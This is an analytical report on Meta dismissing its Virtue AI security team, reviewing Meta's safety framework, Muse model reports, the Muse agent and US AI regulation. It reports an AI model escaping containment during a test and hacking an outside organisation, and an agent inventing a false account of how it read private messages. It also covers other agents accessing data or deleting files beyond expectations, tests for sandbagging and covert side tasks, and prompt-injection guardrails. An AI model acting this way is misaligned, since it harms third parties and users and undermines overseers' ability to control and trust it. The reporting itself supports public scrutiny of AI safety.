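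In 2025 Meta changed how it decides whether a new feature is safe to release. Until then, human reviewers checked new features for threats to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or toxic content, and product teams couldn't release an update without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the US broadcaster NPR, used internal documents to show that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

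Suppose a team wants Instagram to suggest new contacts to teenagers. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire, and software immediately returns a list of risks and requirements, perhaps including a rule against suggesting adults whom other teenagers have blocked. Once the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements, it can launch the feature. A person may still review the feature if it involves a new kind of risk or the team wants advice, but in most cases the team decides whether to ask for a review.

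Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, said the change would "simplify decision-making". Meta added that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, and that people would still handle new and complex questions. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Decisions about products in the European Union, where the law is stricter, were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

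Former employees disagreed about the plan. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could remove duplicated work as long as people kept checking it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried. Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and Krieger said self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed serious risks.

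In October 2025 Meta cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its risk organisation, including those of some reviewers. Protti said the reason was that technology could now handle routine processes, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Meta did not say how many of those affected found other work in the company.

Meta's assurances have changed little. In 2022 Meta said it was still committed to the goals of Responsible Innovation, in 2023 that it was still investing in responsible AI, and in 2026 that it was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. It has made such promises both when it kept the staff and when it let them go, so Stone's assurance gives little idea of what will happen to the Virtue AI team's work.

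### Safety staff inside product teams

Moving safety staff into product teams can improve their work. Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers gain from understanding each other's goals, methods and constraints.

Suppose a security specialist sits with the engineers building an email agent. The specialist hears that they plan to give the agent access to users' files, and persuades them to add a confirmation step while they are still designing it. A reviewer in a separate department might first see the agent a week before launch, when adding that step would mean rebuilding part of it and delaying the launch.

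In that final week, however, the separate reviewer has the advantage, because they can refuse approval without annoying their own boss. The specialist reports to the manager who wants to launch and who decides the specialist's pay and promotion. Kompella therefore advises companies to involve ethics staff in development and also to keep a separate layer of risk, legal and compliance oversight. Meta's 2023 reorganisation followed the first half of this advice, but the 2025 changes went against the second half by giving product teams more power to approve their own work.

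Other analysts gave TechTarget less flattering explanations for the 2023 split. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that the Responsible AI team might have contributed too little to revenue. He also thought Meta might be preparing for new laws, which would soon matter more to it than advice from its own ethics staff. In that case, Meta was moving from voluntary caution to legal compliance, which is narrower but still not indifference. Alan Pelz-Sharpe of the firm Deep Analysis argued that "the rush to profit will always win out" unless someone polices AI strictly.

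The case for moving staff supports Meta's record in 2023, when most of the people affected stayed and Meta said they would continue related work. It doesn't help with the Virtue AI team, because Meta had already assigned Li and Song to the product side in June, and in October it dismissed people rather than moving them. To use the same defence, Meta would have to show that others in the product teams had taken over the red teaming and runtime guardrails.

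The earlier closures that critics cite are better evidence that Meta prefers to let product teams judge their own risks than that it neglects security. The reviewers and ethics staff mainly judged products that other people had built, while Meta hired the Virtue AI team largely to make its products more secure. A company may dislike independent reviewers and still want good security engineers, because customers abandon an agent that leaks their contracts. The closures would be much more relevant if the Virtue AI team had asked for the power to block a launch.

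### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI has lost safety staff more publicly. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people (Fortune, 2025). Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark Goldman and Kahn (2024) used in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Press reports also said that OpenAI had never given the team all the computing power it had promised, which is a more useful complaint because company records could confirm or refute it.

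Others left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 remained of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. He said that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "individually giving up". A quarrel with one manager does not explain so many separate decisions well. In October, The Obsolete Newsletter reported that OpenAI was also disbanding its AGI readiness team and that Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on the subject, had resigned after more than six years.

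David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI was reported one day after the Virtue AI dismissal. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, quotes his argument that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable.

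Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which rely on slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had shelved a launch that same week after the model failed its safety tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Even a resignation by a well-informed insider doesn't prove that a company ignores safety. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) ("An OpenAI veteran's resignation letter reveals the truth Altman least wants to admit"), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, collected comments from readers who questioned the motives of people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience and wanted them to disclose how much company stock they had sold.

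Leike and Robinson chose to leave and gave their reasons, whereas Meta dismissed the Virtue AI team. A dismissal should be a more direct guide to a company's priorities than a resignation, because it is evidence of the company's own view of the people it dismissed. But the only reason on record for this dismissal comes from Meta, which has an interest in making it sound harmless.

The Wall Street Journal reported a closer parallel on the same day as Gold's article. Three alignment and safety researchers had left OpenAI, and the company confirmed that it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to 爱范儿. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company had disclosed too little. He accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal every technical secret. But he thought that OpenAI would look reasonable if the researchers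 had passed on a design that competitors wanted, and much worse if they had circulated evidence of a danger that managers were hiding.

Meta's explanation has the same weakness and is even vaguer. OpenAI at least accused its researchers of breaking a particular policy, which an outside investigator could compare with what they did. Meta's explanation of "clashing work styles" doesn't identify any rule or event to check.

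### How much one dismissal should change a reader's mind

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Here the observation is the dismissal, the first hypothesis is that Meta gives safety low priority, and the rival is that it doesn't. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose 200 companies have each just hired a safety team, and 100 of them give safety low priority. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these companies should put the chance that it gives safety low priority at 50 percent. Within four months, 15 of the low-priority companies and 10 of the others dismiss their teams, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Of the 25 companies that dismissed their teams, 15 give safety low priority, so learning of a dismissal raises the chance from 50 to 60 percent.

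Now suppose that 30 of the low-priority companies dismiss their team while the other figure stays at 10. The ratio is 3, and the chance rises to 30/40, or 75 percent. The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, which is 75 percent again.

The ratio depends on how often companies that take safety seriously also dismiss new teams. That rate is probably not tiny, because people who join a large company from a startup often leave early whatever their field, and this keeps the ratio down. The ratio could even be below 1, since a company that depends on its security staff might quickly replace a team that works badly, while an indifferent one might keep the same team for show. If 8 low-priority companies and 10 of the others dismissed their teams, the chance that a dismissal came from a low-priority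 company would fall to 8/18, or 44 percent.

Anyone who counts the dismissal against Meta should also count the hire in its favour. Suppose a reader thought before June that there was a 50 percent chance Meta did not value safety, and that companies that value safety are twice as likely to hire such a team. News of the hire would lower that chance to 33 percent. The dismissal would then raise it to 43 percent if companies that do not value safety are 1.5 times as likely to dismiss the team, or to 60 percent if they are three times as likely. In the first case, the reader would still think slightly better of Meta than before the hire.

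More facts about the dismissal could change the ratio a great deal. If 12 in 100 low-priority companies would dismiss a team days after it objected in writing to a launch, but only 1 in 100 of the others would, proof that Meta did this would have a ratio of 12 and raise the chance from 50 to 92 percent. Evidence that Meta had withheld engineers, computing power or access to unreleased models that it had promised in June would also raise the ratio. Evidence that the team had missed deadlines, or that other teams Meta hired had left just as quickly, would bring the ratio closer to 1.

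### When several closures count for more than one

If the closure of 2022, the split of 2023, the automation of 2025 and the dismissal of 2026 were independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the chance would rise from 50 to 84 percent.

The multiplication is valid only if a low regard for safety made each event more likely. Suppose instead that Meta closed Responsible Innovation because revenue was falling, split up Responsible AI because it was rushing into generative AI, automated reviews because the software had improved, and dismissed the Virtue AI team after a personal quarrel. A company that valued safety might have been about as likely to do each of these things. Each ratio would then be close to 1, and so would their product. A run of closures therefore supports the critics' argument more than a single closure does only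 if Meta's attitude to safety was a common cause.

General cost-cutting could be another common cause of the closures. Fortune (2023) reported that companies across the technology industry were shrinking their AI ethics teams as they tried to save money. Twitter cut its team days before Elon Musk's first mass layoffs there, and Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team in March 2023. Project OT, as Stan described it, was not aimed at safety teams either. If one savings drive led to several closures, a critic who treats each closure as separate evidence of indifference is counting the same fact several times.

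Cost-cutting isn't a complete excuse, though, because a company that is short of money still chooses what to cut. According to Fortune, ethics research was among the first things companies cut because they considered it superfluous. A fair test would compare safety teams with other teams of similar size in the same year. If Meta closed three out of ten small safety teams and three out of ten other small teams, safety teams fared no worse than the rest. If it closed three out of ten safety teams and one out of twenty others, safety teams were six times as likely to be closed, and the critics would have a strong case. These figures are also invented, but Meta's staffing records should contain the real ones.

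A list of closures is also one-sided, because it leaves out the teams that Meta created or kept. Anyone looking for abandoned projects at a company this large will find some in almost any field. A fair count would include the hiring of the Virtue AI team and the safety tests that Meta now runs on its models.

The most plausible common cause in Meta's record is that the company prefers to move fast and to let the people who build a product decide how much risk to accept. The 2025 documents support this directly, since they describe product teams gaining that power. The 2023 reorganisation fits fairly well, because Meta moved safety staff towards its products without explaining who would check those products independently. The evidence for 2022 is weaker and supports falling revenue as the cause at least as strongly. The dismissal fits this pattern only if the clash was about launch dates or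 who could stop a release.

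## The safety work Meta was doing without the team

Outsiders can partly check Stone's assurance that Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk, because Meta has published its rules for its most capable models and the results of several rounds of tests. It issued the current rules and its first report on a Muse model in April 2026, two months before it hired the Virtue AI team, so it had started work on catastrophic risks without them. Its record on the everyday security of AI agents, the team's main field, is harder to judge.

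### How Meta decides whether a model is too dangerous

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three kinds of catastrophe: people might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, people might use one to carry out large cyberattacks, or Meta might lose control of the model itself. Meta also discusses nuclear risks and AI that operates machinery such as drones, but considers the tests for these too immature to set thresholds. Version 2 of the framework, dated 7 April 2026, appears to still be in force.

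Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that causes huge financial losses, and writes a scenario that could lead to it. In one scenario, criminals break into a company with ordinary security and hold its data to ransom, far more cheaply than they could without AI. Meta then works out which abilities a model would need for this and designs tests for them.

The framework covers an outcome only if it has a plausible cause, would do enormous harm, couldn't be achieved with existing tools, and would be either immediate or impossible to repair. An email agent that sends one confidential contract to a stranger falls far short of these criteria, so Meta leaves most such failures to its ordinary product reviews. The framework is therefore good evidence of Meta's approach to frontier risk, but only weak evidence of how the company handles most of the problems Virtue AI's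 products addressed.

One passage in the framework concerns the team's field. Meta tests how easily prompt injection can mislead its models in common agent tasks, and it uses its own guardrail software, LlamaFirewall, to scan inputs and inspect a model's written reasoning for signs of an attack. Meta therefore had a runtime guardrail before the Virtue AI team arrived, though the framework contains no figures on how many attacks the guardrail stops.

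When Meta wants to know how dangerous a new model's hacking abilities could be, staff test a version without safeguards to see the worst it can do. They give it a set of simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If its success rate stays below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk as moderate or lower and doesn't need to run harder tests.

Ten tries make 75 percent fairly easy to reach. If a model has a probability p of solving a puzzle on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the puzzle at least once is

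1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 0.75 when p is about 0.13. A model that fails 87 percent of its individual tries can therefore trigger the next stage. This is sensible for a screening test, which should err on the side of raising the alarm.

Say the model scores 80 percent in one category. Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and cannot release it until it has taken harder tests. In one of them, the model has to break into a simulated corporate network and reach its goal without setting off the standard alarms. If it succeeds on one such network within ten tries, the high rating stands. Staff then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for attack code, and test whether a skilled attacker could get around them. Meta can release the model only if the safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

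| Risk level before safeguards | Meaning since April 2026 | Rule in 2025 | Rule since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Release | Deploy |
| High | Releasing it could contribute substantially | Do not release | Deploy once tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Merely developing it further could contribute substantially, or releasing it could be essential to a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting | Stop | Develop further only if the risk is acceptable; deploy only once it is moderate |

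Meta gives examples of what it would accept as adequate. On BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when the questioner uses common tricks to get round its safeguards. These minimums are lenient. If answers were independent, a model that barely met the 40 percent minimum would handle five such questions in a row safely only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). One unsafe answer is far from enough to make a weapon, and Meta's models may do much better than the minimum, but safeguards at this level would not stop a persistent user.

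To assess the risk of losing control of a model, Meta checks whether it can finish two-hour programming jobs alone, deliberately change its performance in a test, or carry out a side task that conflicts with its main one. If a model can do any of these, Meta gives it harder tests, some of them based on the work of a senior research engineer at Meta. Staff also measure what a model tends to do, because an ability to deceive is much less worrying in a model that rarely uses it.

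Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk make the main decisions. They assign the risk level, and the director is responsible for the tests and reports. The director works under the chief AI officer, who must approve a release. Alexandr Wang joined Meta as chief AI officer and also leads the lab that builds the large models, so the person with the strongest reason to release a model can also block it. This arrangement at least makes it clear whom to hold responsible. But no outsider has to agree to a release, and the board's role is general oversight of compliance.

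Employees who think Meta is breaking these rules will be able to report it anonymously, under a procedure that Meta was still developing in April. Their reports will go to internal governance staff, but also to the chief AI officer and the director, who may be the people they are complaining about.

Meta published the first version in February 2025, in line with international safety commitments it had signed the previous May. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. To rate a model high or critical, Meta originally asked whether the model would be essential to a catastrophe. Meta now mostly asks whether the model would be a material factor, which is a lower bar, so more models should reach the high level.

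At the same time, Meta made the consequences milder by replacing "stop" and "do not release" with conditions that it judges itself. The whole system now depends on how honestly Meta tests its safeguards. A supporter of the change could reasonably argue that a dangerous ability matters little if the safeguards work, and that companies tend to ignore absolute bans when they become expensive. Meta also promises to protect the weights of a critical model, the numbers that make up a trained AI, only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The rule for high-risk models has no such qualification, although those models are less dangerous.

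### The safety reports for the Muse models

Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was the first model from MSL. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new framework and the model's safety report together. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and covers the risks in the framework as well as ordinary harmful content. It includes test prompts and estimates of statistical uncertainty, which help other researchers repeat the work and judge how certain the results are.

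Without safeguards, Muse Spark reached the high level for chemical and biological risk, according to PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, an automated news summary. Meta released the model after adding several layers of protection and reported refusal rates on dangerous questions as good as any in the industry. Under the 2025 wording, a high rating meant "do not release", so the rewritten rule applied to the first Muse model. Meta presented that rule and the test results together. It may have updated its rules to match what it had learned from testing the model or, less charitably, it may have needed a rule the model could pass. Meta had also lowered the threshold for a high rating, so Muse Spark might not have received one under the old definition.

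In June Meta followed with Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer and has several agents work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* used some of the tests and concluded that the risk levels had not changed. Meta had just examined the original model, so a shorter check is reasonable if it covers the abilities that longer reasoning improves most.

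Meta's July report on the next version, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, covered alignment in unusual detail. Staff examined whether the model's actions matched its beliefs and whether it acknowledged earlier misbehaviour. They also interviewed it about its training, before release and while it was in use. Such interviews are weak evidence of what a model will do, because training also shapes its answers about itself. But they support Stone's claim that alignment was among MSL's concerns, and Meta had little commercial reason to publish them.

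On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet without authorisation during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked an outside organisation that Meta did not name. In a letter to Zuckerberg two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta isolated models under test, how it detected unusual behaviour as it happened, and how it decided to weaken safeguards for an evaluation.

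To Meta's credit, it was testing for a real danger and made the failure public. But it let a model attack a third party's computers, which undermines its effort to show that it can control powerful models. Preventing this mostly requires security measures such as closing network connections, limiting permissions and watching for odd behaviour. The Virtue AI team had experience with simulated workplaces for agents and had joined Meta only weeks before the disclosure. No report connects the team with the evaluation, and the test may have taken place before any of its members started work.

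Under the framework, Meta should promptly update a model's safety report if the model is involved in a major incident. A revised report on Muse Spark 1.1 would be the natural place to explain which barrier failed and what Meta changed.

Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September. Wang said its usability improvements would help with personal agents that work around the clock, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). An updated model needs a new safety report if Meta has used much more computing power or materially increased the model's abilities in the risk areas, which can happen when Meta connects it to new tools. Meta decides whether an update is big enough to count, so frequent small releases could add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a report.

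Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, ten days after Semafor reported the dismissal. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable to date. Developers could use Muse Wonder immediately, and Meta planned to add it to its personal agent soon.

Meta published a model card, a summary of a model's tests and limits, with the launch. According to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), Meta could not rule out that the models would reach the high risk level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all the areas it assessed. Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and said a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available soon.

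The framework requires a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" but sets no deadline. If Meta had finished the additional evaluations and only needed time to write them up, the delay did little harm. If it was still running them, it had released its most capable model before it knew all the results. The dates of the test runs would show which was the case.

The Muse Wonder launch is also weak evidence of how Meta manages without the Virtue AI team, because Meta must have trained the model and done much of the testing while the team was still there. The first model that Meta tests entirely after the dismissal will be better evidence.

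Muse Wonder's persistence is one of its selling points, but it also creates a security problem. Meta trained the model to try other approaches when it meets an obstacle, and measures this persistence with a test called FocusBench. Looking for another copy of a file is helpful when the original is damaged, but a breach of privacy when the user has refused access. Meta says that the model checks with users before important actions, and the company also recommends that a person confirm anything irreversible. A good security test would count how often the model tries to get around a refusal, and a team like Virtue AI's would be well placed to design one.

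### Outside testers and grades

Irregular, an outside company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, also examined Muse Spark under a new collaboration with Meta. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes two sets of Irregular's tests. One contains attacks with several stages, and the other contains short tasks in network security, finding and exploiting software flaws, and avoiding detection. The model showed solid basic knowledge on the short tasks. Irregular keeps its tests private, so Meta could not easily train a model to pass them, which makes them more informative than public tests.

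The University of Maryland's role was more limited. Its researchers had worked with Scale AI and others to develop PropensityBench, which puts models in realistic high-stakes situations. The university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that scientists at MSL used it on Muse Spark before the release. Meta therefore ran the test itself, using a benchmark that was only partly independent, since Meta had invested billions of dollars in Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

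Meta does less well in broader assessments. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, has outside experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and how much a company discloses. In December 2025 Meta received a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute favours much stricter limits on AI than Meta does, but it applied the same criteria to Meta's rivals, so Meta's grade relative to theirs is more informative than the D alone.

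That grade came four months before the new framework and the first Muse report. Companies earn credit on the index for measures like named decision-makers, tests for loss of control and published results, so Meta's 2026 work should count in its favour, though the August hack and the late Muse Wonder report should count against it.

### Who leads the work

Meta does not name its director of alignment and risk in the framework. The best-known safety researcher at MSL is Summer Yue, whom press reports earlier in 2026 called its director of alignment. The titles are similar enough that Yue may well hold the job. Yue announced the Muse Spark report in a post that Meta's AI account shared, according to PulseAugur.

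Some of MSL's safety staff came from an earlier and far more expensive deal. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI in 2025 mainly to get Wang and the best people from Scale's safety, evaluations and alignment lab. If they are right, specialists in testing AI were among the first people Meta wanted for the new division. These specialists had been at Meta for about a year when the Virtue AI team arrived. This makes Stone's claim about continuing work more credible, because the people doing most of the work on frontier risk were probably not among those dismissed.

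It may also have made the newcomers' position awkward. Both groups knew how to attack AI systems and measure their failures, and the established group already worked under Wang. Nobody has reported a conflict between them, but if their responsibilities overlapped, Meta could have decided it did not need both.

Meta does not appear to have announced a replacement for the Virtue AI team or a change in its safety leadership since October.

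### The Muse agent and private messages

The product closest to the team's expertise is Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September. Muse needs access to a user's accounts and files to do tasks such as cancelling unused subscriptions or haggling over a price. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel, which allows, blocks or asks the user about each action Muse proposes.

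Users can let Muse read their email but not send any, or give it permission for a single purchase or a limited time. This is the kind of permission monitor that Virtue AI sold to businesses. It is not public whether Virtue AI's former staff worked on Sentinel. Meta's executives recognised that people who have to approve every small step soon approve everything without reading it, so Muse asks only about more sensitive actions. Yue knew from experience how badly an agent can go wrong. Axios recalls her account of an agent that deleted files from her Mac while running on OpenClaw, a program unrelated to Muse.

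In late September, Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc. magazine, wrote that Muse had read private messages on his Mac. On iPhones and iPads, apps can't open each other's data by default. Macs have a setting called Full Disk Access, which lets an app read almost everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. Aten said he had not turned it on, according to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026). Stone replied that Muse can read messages only if the user enables both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector in Muse.

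Reece (2026) tested part of this in *Muse privacy and trust*. Reece, a Mac developer, added code to his own app to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried through another app that had permission, and macOS displayed a warning that Aten would probably have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse almost certainly can't read the database without permission.

But Apple controls only one of the two permissions, Full Disk Access, and Reece's experiment is good evidence that it works. Meta controls the other, the Messages connector, which Reece did not test. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, quotes Aten's later statement that he had declined to connect Messages but afterwards found the connector switched on. If so, Muse may be recording users' choices incorrectly. Aten could also have granted both permissions without realising it, for example while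 clicking through the installation. Heer found Aten's account confusing because it did not clearly describe the circumstances.

Both explanations show a limit of permission systems. Sentinel can only enforce the settings it has, so if the connector was on by mistake, it would presumably have treated reading the messages as allowed. When Aten asked Muse how it knew what was in his messages, it apparently invented an explanation about reading his notifications, which made the dispute harder to resolve. An agent that gives false accounts of its own actions is an unreliable source, so investigators need a separate log of which files it opened and when.

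On 2 October Apple announced that it would add controls to ensure that users grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action". Gruber (2026) points out in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* that Apple's post named no app. Heer considers the announcement a clear response to Aten's column, and Reuters also linked the two, but Apple declined to comment further. Semafor's article about the Virtue AI team appeared the same day, but there is no evidence that it and Apple's announcement were connected.

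Meta was not the only company with this problem. In August, Fortune (2026) reported similar worries about a feature that lets ChatGPT search Apple's Messages. One critic, Walsh, compared it to spyware. Encryption protects a message in transit between two phones, but a program on the recipient's computer can read it once it arrives. The sender has no say in this, even though the message may be more sensitive for them than for the user who installed the agent.

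In November the complaints came from inside Meta. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that Muse reminded an employee, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Muse may technically have had permission. But if employees of the company that built it were surprised by what it could read, ordinary users probably understand its permissions even less.

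The complaints show that the work Meta had hired the Virtue AI team to do was unfinished when it dismissed them. The evidence doesn't establish that the team would have prevented the complaints. Muse reached the public more than three weeks before news of the dismissal, so the team was probably still at Meta when the company settled the main features.

### Staff, computing power and delays

Meta promises in its framework that the director of alignment and risk will have enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work, but it gives no figures. The length of a safety report doesn't show how many people worked on it. It is also unclear how many of them work on agent security, where losing even a small team could matter.

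Computing power is a separate constraint, because safety tests use the same chips as training. Suppose a model's safeguards fail against a new kind of attack, and the testers need 1,000 chips for a week to retrain and retest the model. If another group has already booked the chips for the next model, the testers have to wait, accept a smaller test or persuade someone senior to intervene. The published reports cover only the tests Meta ran, so they don't show how often testers wanted a larger one.

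The most important of these unknowns is whether anyone can delay a release in practice. On paper, the director can demand more tests or safeguards, and the chief AI officer can withhold approval. There seems to be no public case of either one holding back a Muse model against the wishes of the people launching it. That may be because the models passed every test on time, or because the testers learned not to ask for delays. The outside auditors Meta has agreed to hire could look for records of requests to delay a launch, including any from the Virtue AI team.

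## Regulatory pressure and the timing of the dismissal

Gold placed the departures "amid new calls for regulation in Washington", which could refer to several disputes at the time. Since June the Trump administration had forced one company to withdraw its best models, considered a national AI regulator and then agreed a voluntary accord with Meta and five other companies. They signed it three days before Semafor's article appeared. It could therefore look as if Meta had promised safety and dropped its safety experts in the same week. Whether that impression is fair depends on what Meta had promised and when it decided to let the team go.

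| Date in 2026 | Event | Distance from Semafor's report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump issues an executive order on reviewing the most capable AI models | 122 days before |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | 112 days before |
| 25 June | Axios reports that Meta is hiring the Virtue AI team | 99 days before |
| Week of 17 August | Trump and Zuckerberg discuss a proposed AI regulator | About six weeks before |
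| 16 September | News outlets report Zuckerberg's case against an industry-wide slowdown | 16 days before |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 3 days before |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines for the accord | 62 days after |

### From a binding order to a voluntary accord

The executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts both steps and describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

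Meta hired the Virtue AI team while those models were unavailable. Axios noted that OpenAI had expanded access to its cybersecurity tools that same week without similar scrutiny, so companies had trouble predicting which releases would provoke the White House. This made people who could test a model and document the results useful for dealing with the government as well as for protecting customers.

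Over the summer the administration considered a more regular system. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US financial firms. The firms fund FINRA and have representatives on its board, but it reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. White House officials wanted the AI version to test advanced models before wide release, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* ("Zuckerberg reportedly spoke to Trump and opposed a national AI regulator", 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting.

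Trump and Zuckerberg discussed the idea of an AI regulator by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed it. Another person familiar with the call said that Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change course, but had asked that the regulator's appointees share Trump's views on AI. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) also reports that Trump placed the call, so it looks less like a lobbying campaign. But a regulator run by people who favour light rules would suit Meta nearly as well as no regulator.

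The other option was a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association runs for films. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, argues that binding reviews of AI repeatedly become voluntary after the industry talks to officials. The order against Anthropic is a large exception, but it was a single intervention and did not set up regular reviews.

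Pressure from outside the government also grew in September. On the 9th, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the review framework and objected to a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A week later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reported that the industry was openly divided over a coordinated slowdown and that worries about AI escaping human control had intensified within days. But the White House was hardly hostile to the companies. In *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, published the day before the accord, Gold (2026) expected visiting chief executives to be celebrated more than reprimanded.

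This sequence could explain both the hire and the dismissal. In June, Meta could have feared that the government would suddenly block a model. By late September, Meta had helped write a voluntary agreement, and Anthropic's models had been back for almost three months. If Meta had wanted the team partly as protection against government intervention, the team had become less valuable. But Meta's June announcement was about products and agents, and those products still needed protection in October, which weakens this explanation.

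### Zuckerberg's case for leaving safety to companies

Zuckerberg said publicly in September that each company should make sure its own technology is safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown*, 2026). He said firms could pause development over safety concerns (Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026), but he objected to an industry-wide slowdown, the approach associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can".

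His main argument was that labs have "a strong natural incentive" to align their agents, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He also counted legal liability as a safeguard.

The argument is fairly strong for the kind of failure the Virtue AI team worked on, since users who discover that an agent has leaked a contract may stop using it. It is weaker when the user never notices, or when someone else suffers the harm. The organisation that Muse Spark 1.1 hacked during a test in August could not punish Meta by switching to a competitor, because it was not choosing between AI assistants. Liability helps in such cases, but only after the damage and only if the victim can identify and prove the cause, and no court award could undo a harm like a biological attack.

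By Zuckerberg's reasoning, Meta also has a commercial incentive to do the team's work well. If customers reward secure agents, a company acting in its own interest will replace the security specialists it dismisses. If Meta leaves the work undone, either the incentive is weaker than he thinks or Meta has misjudged it.

### What Meta promised in the accord

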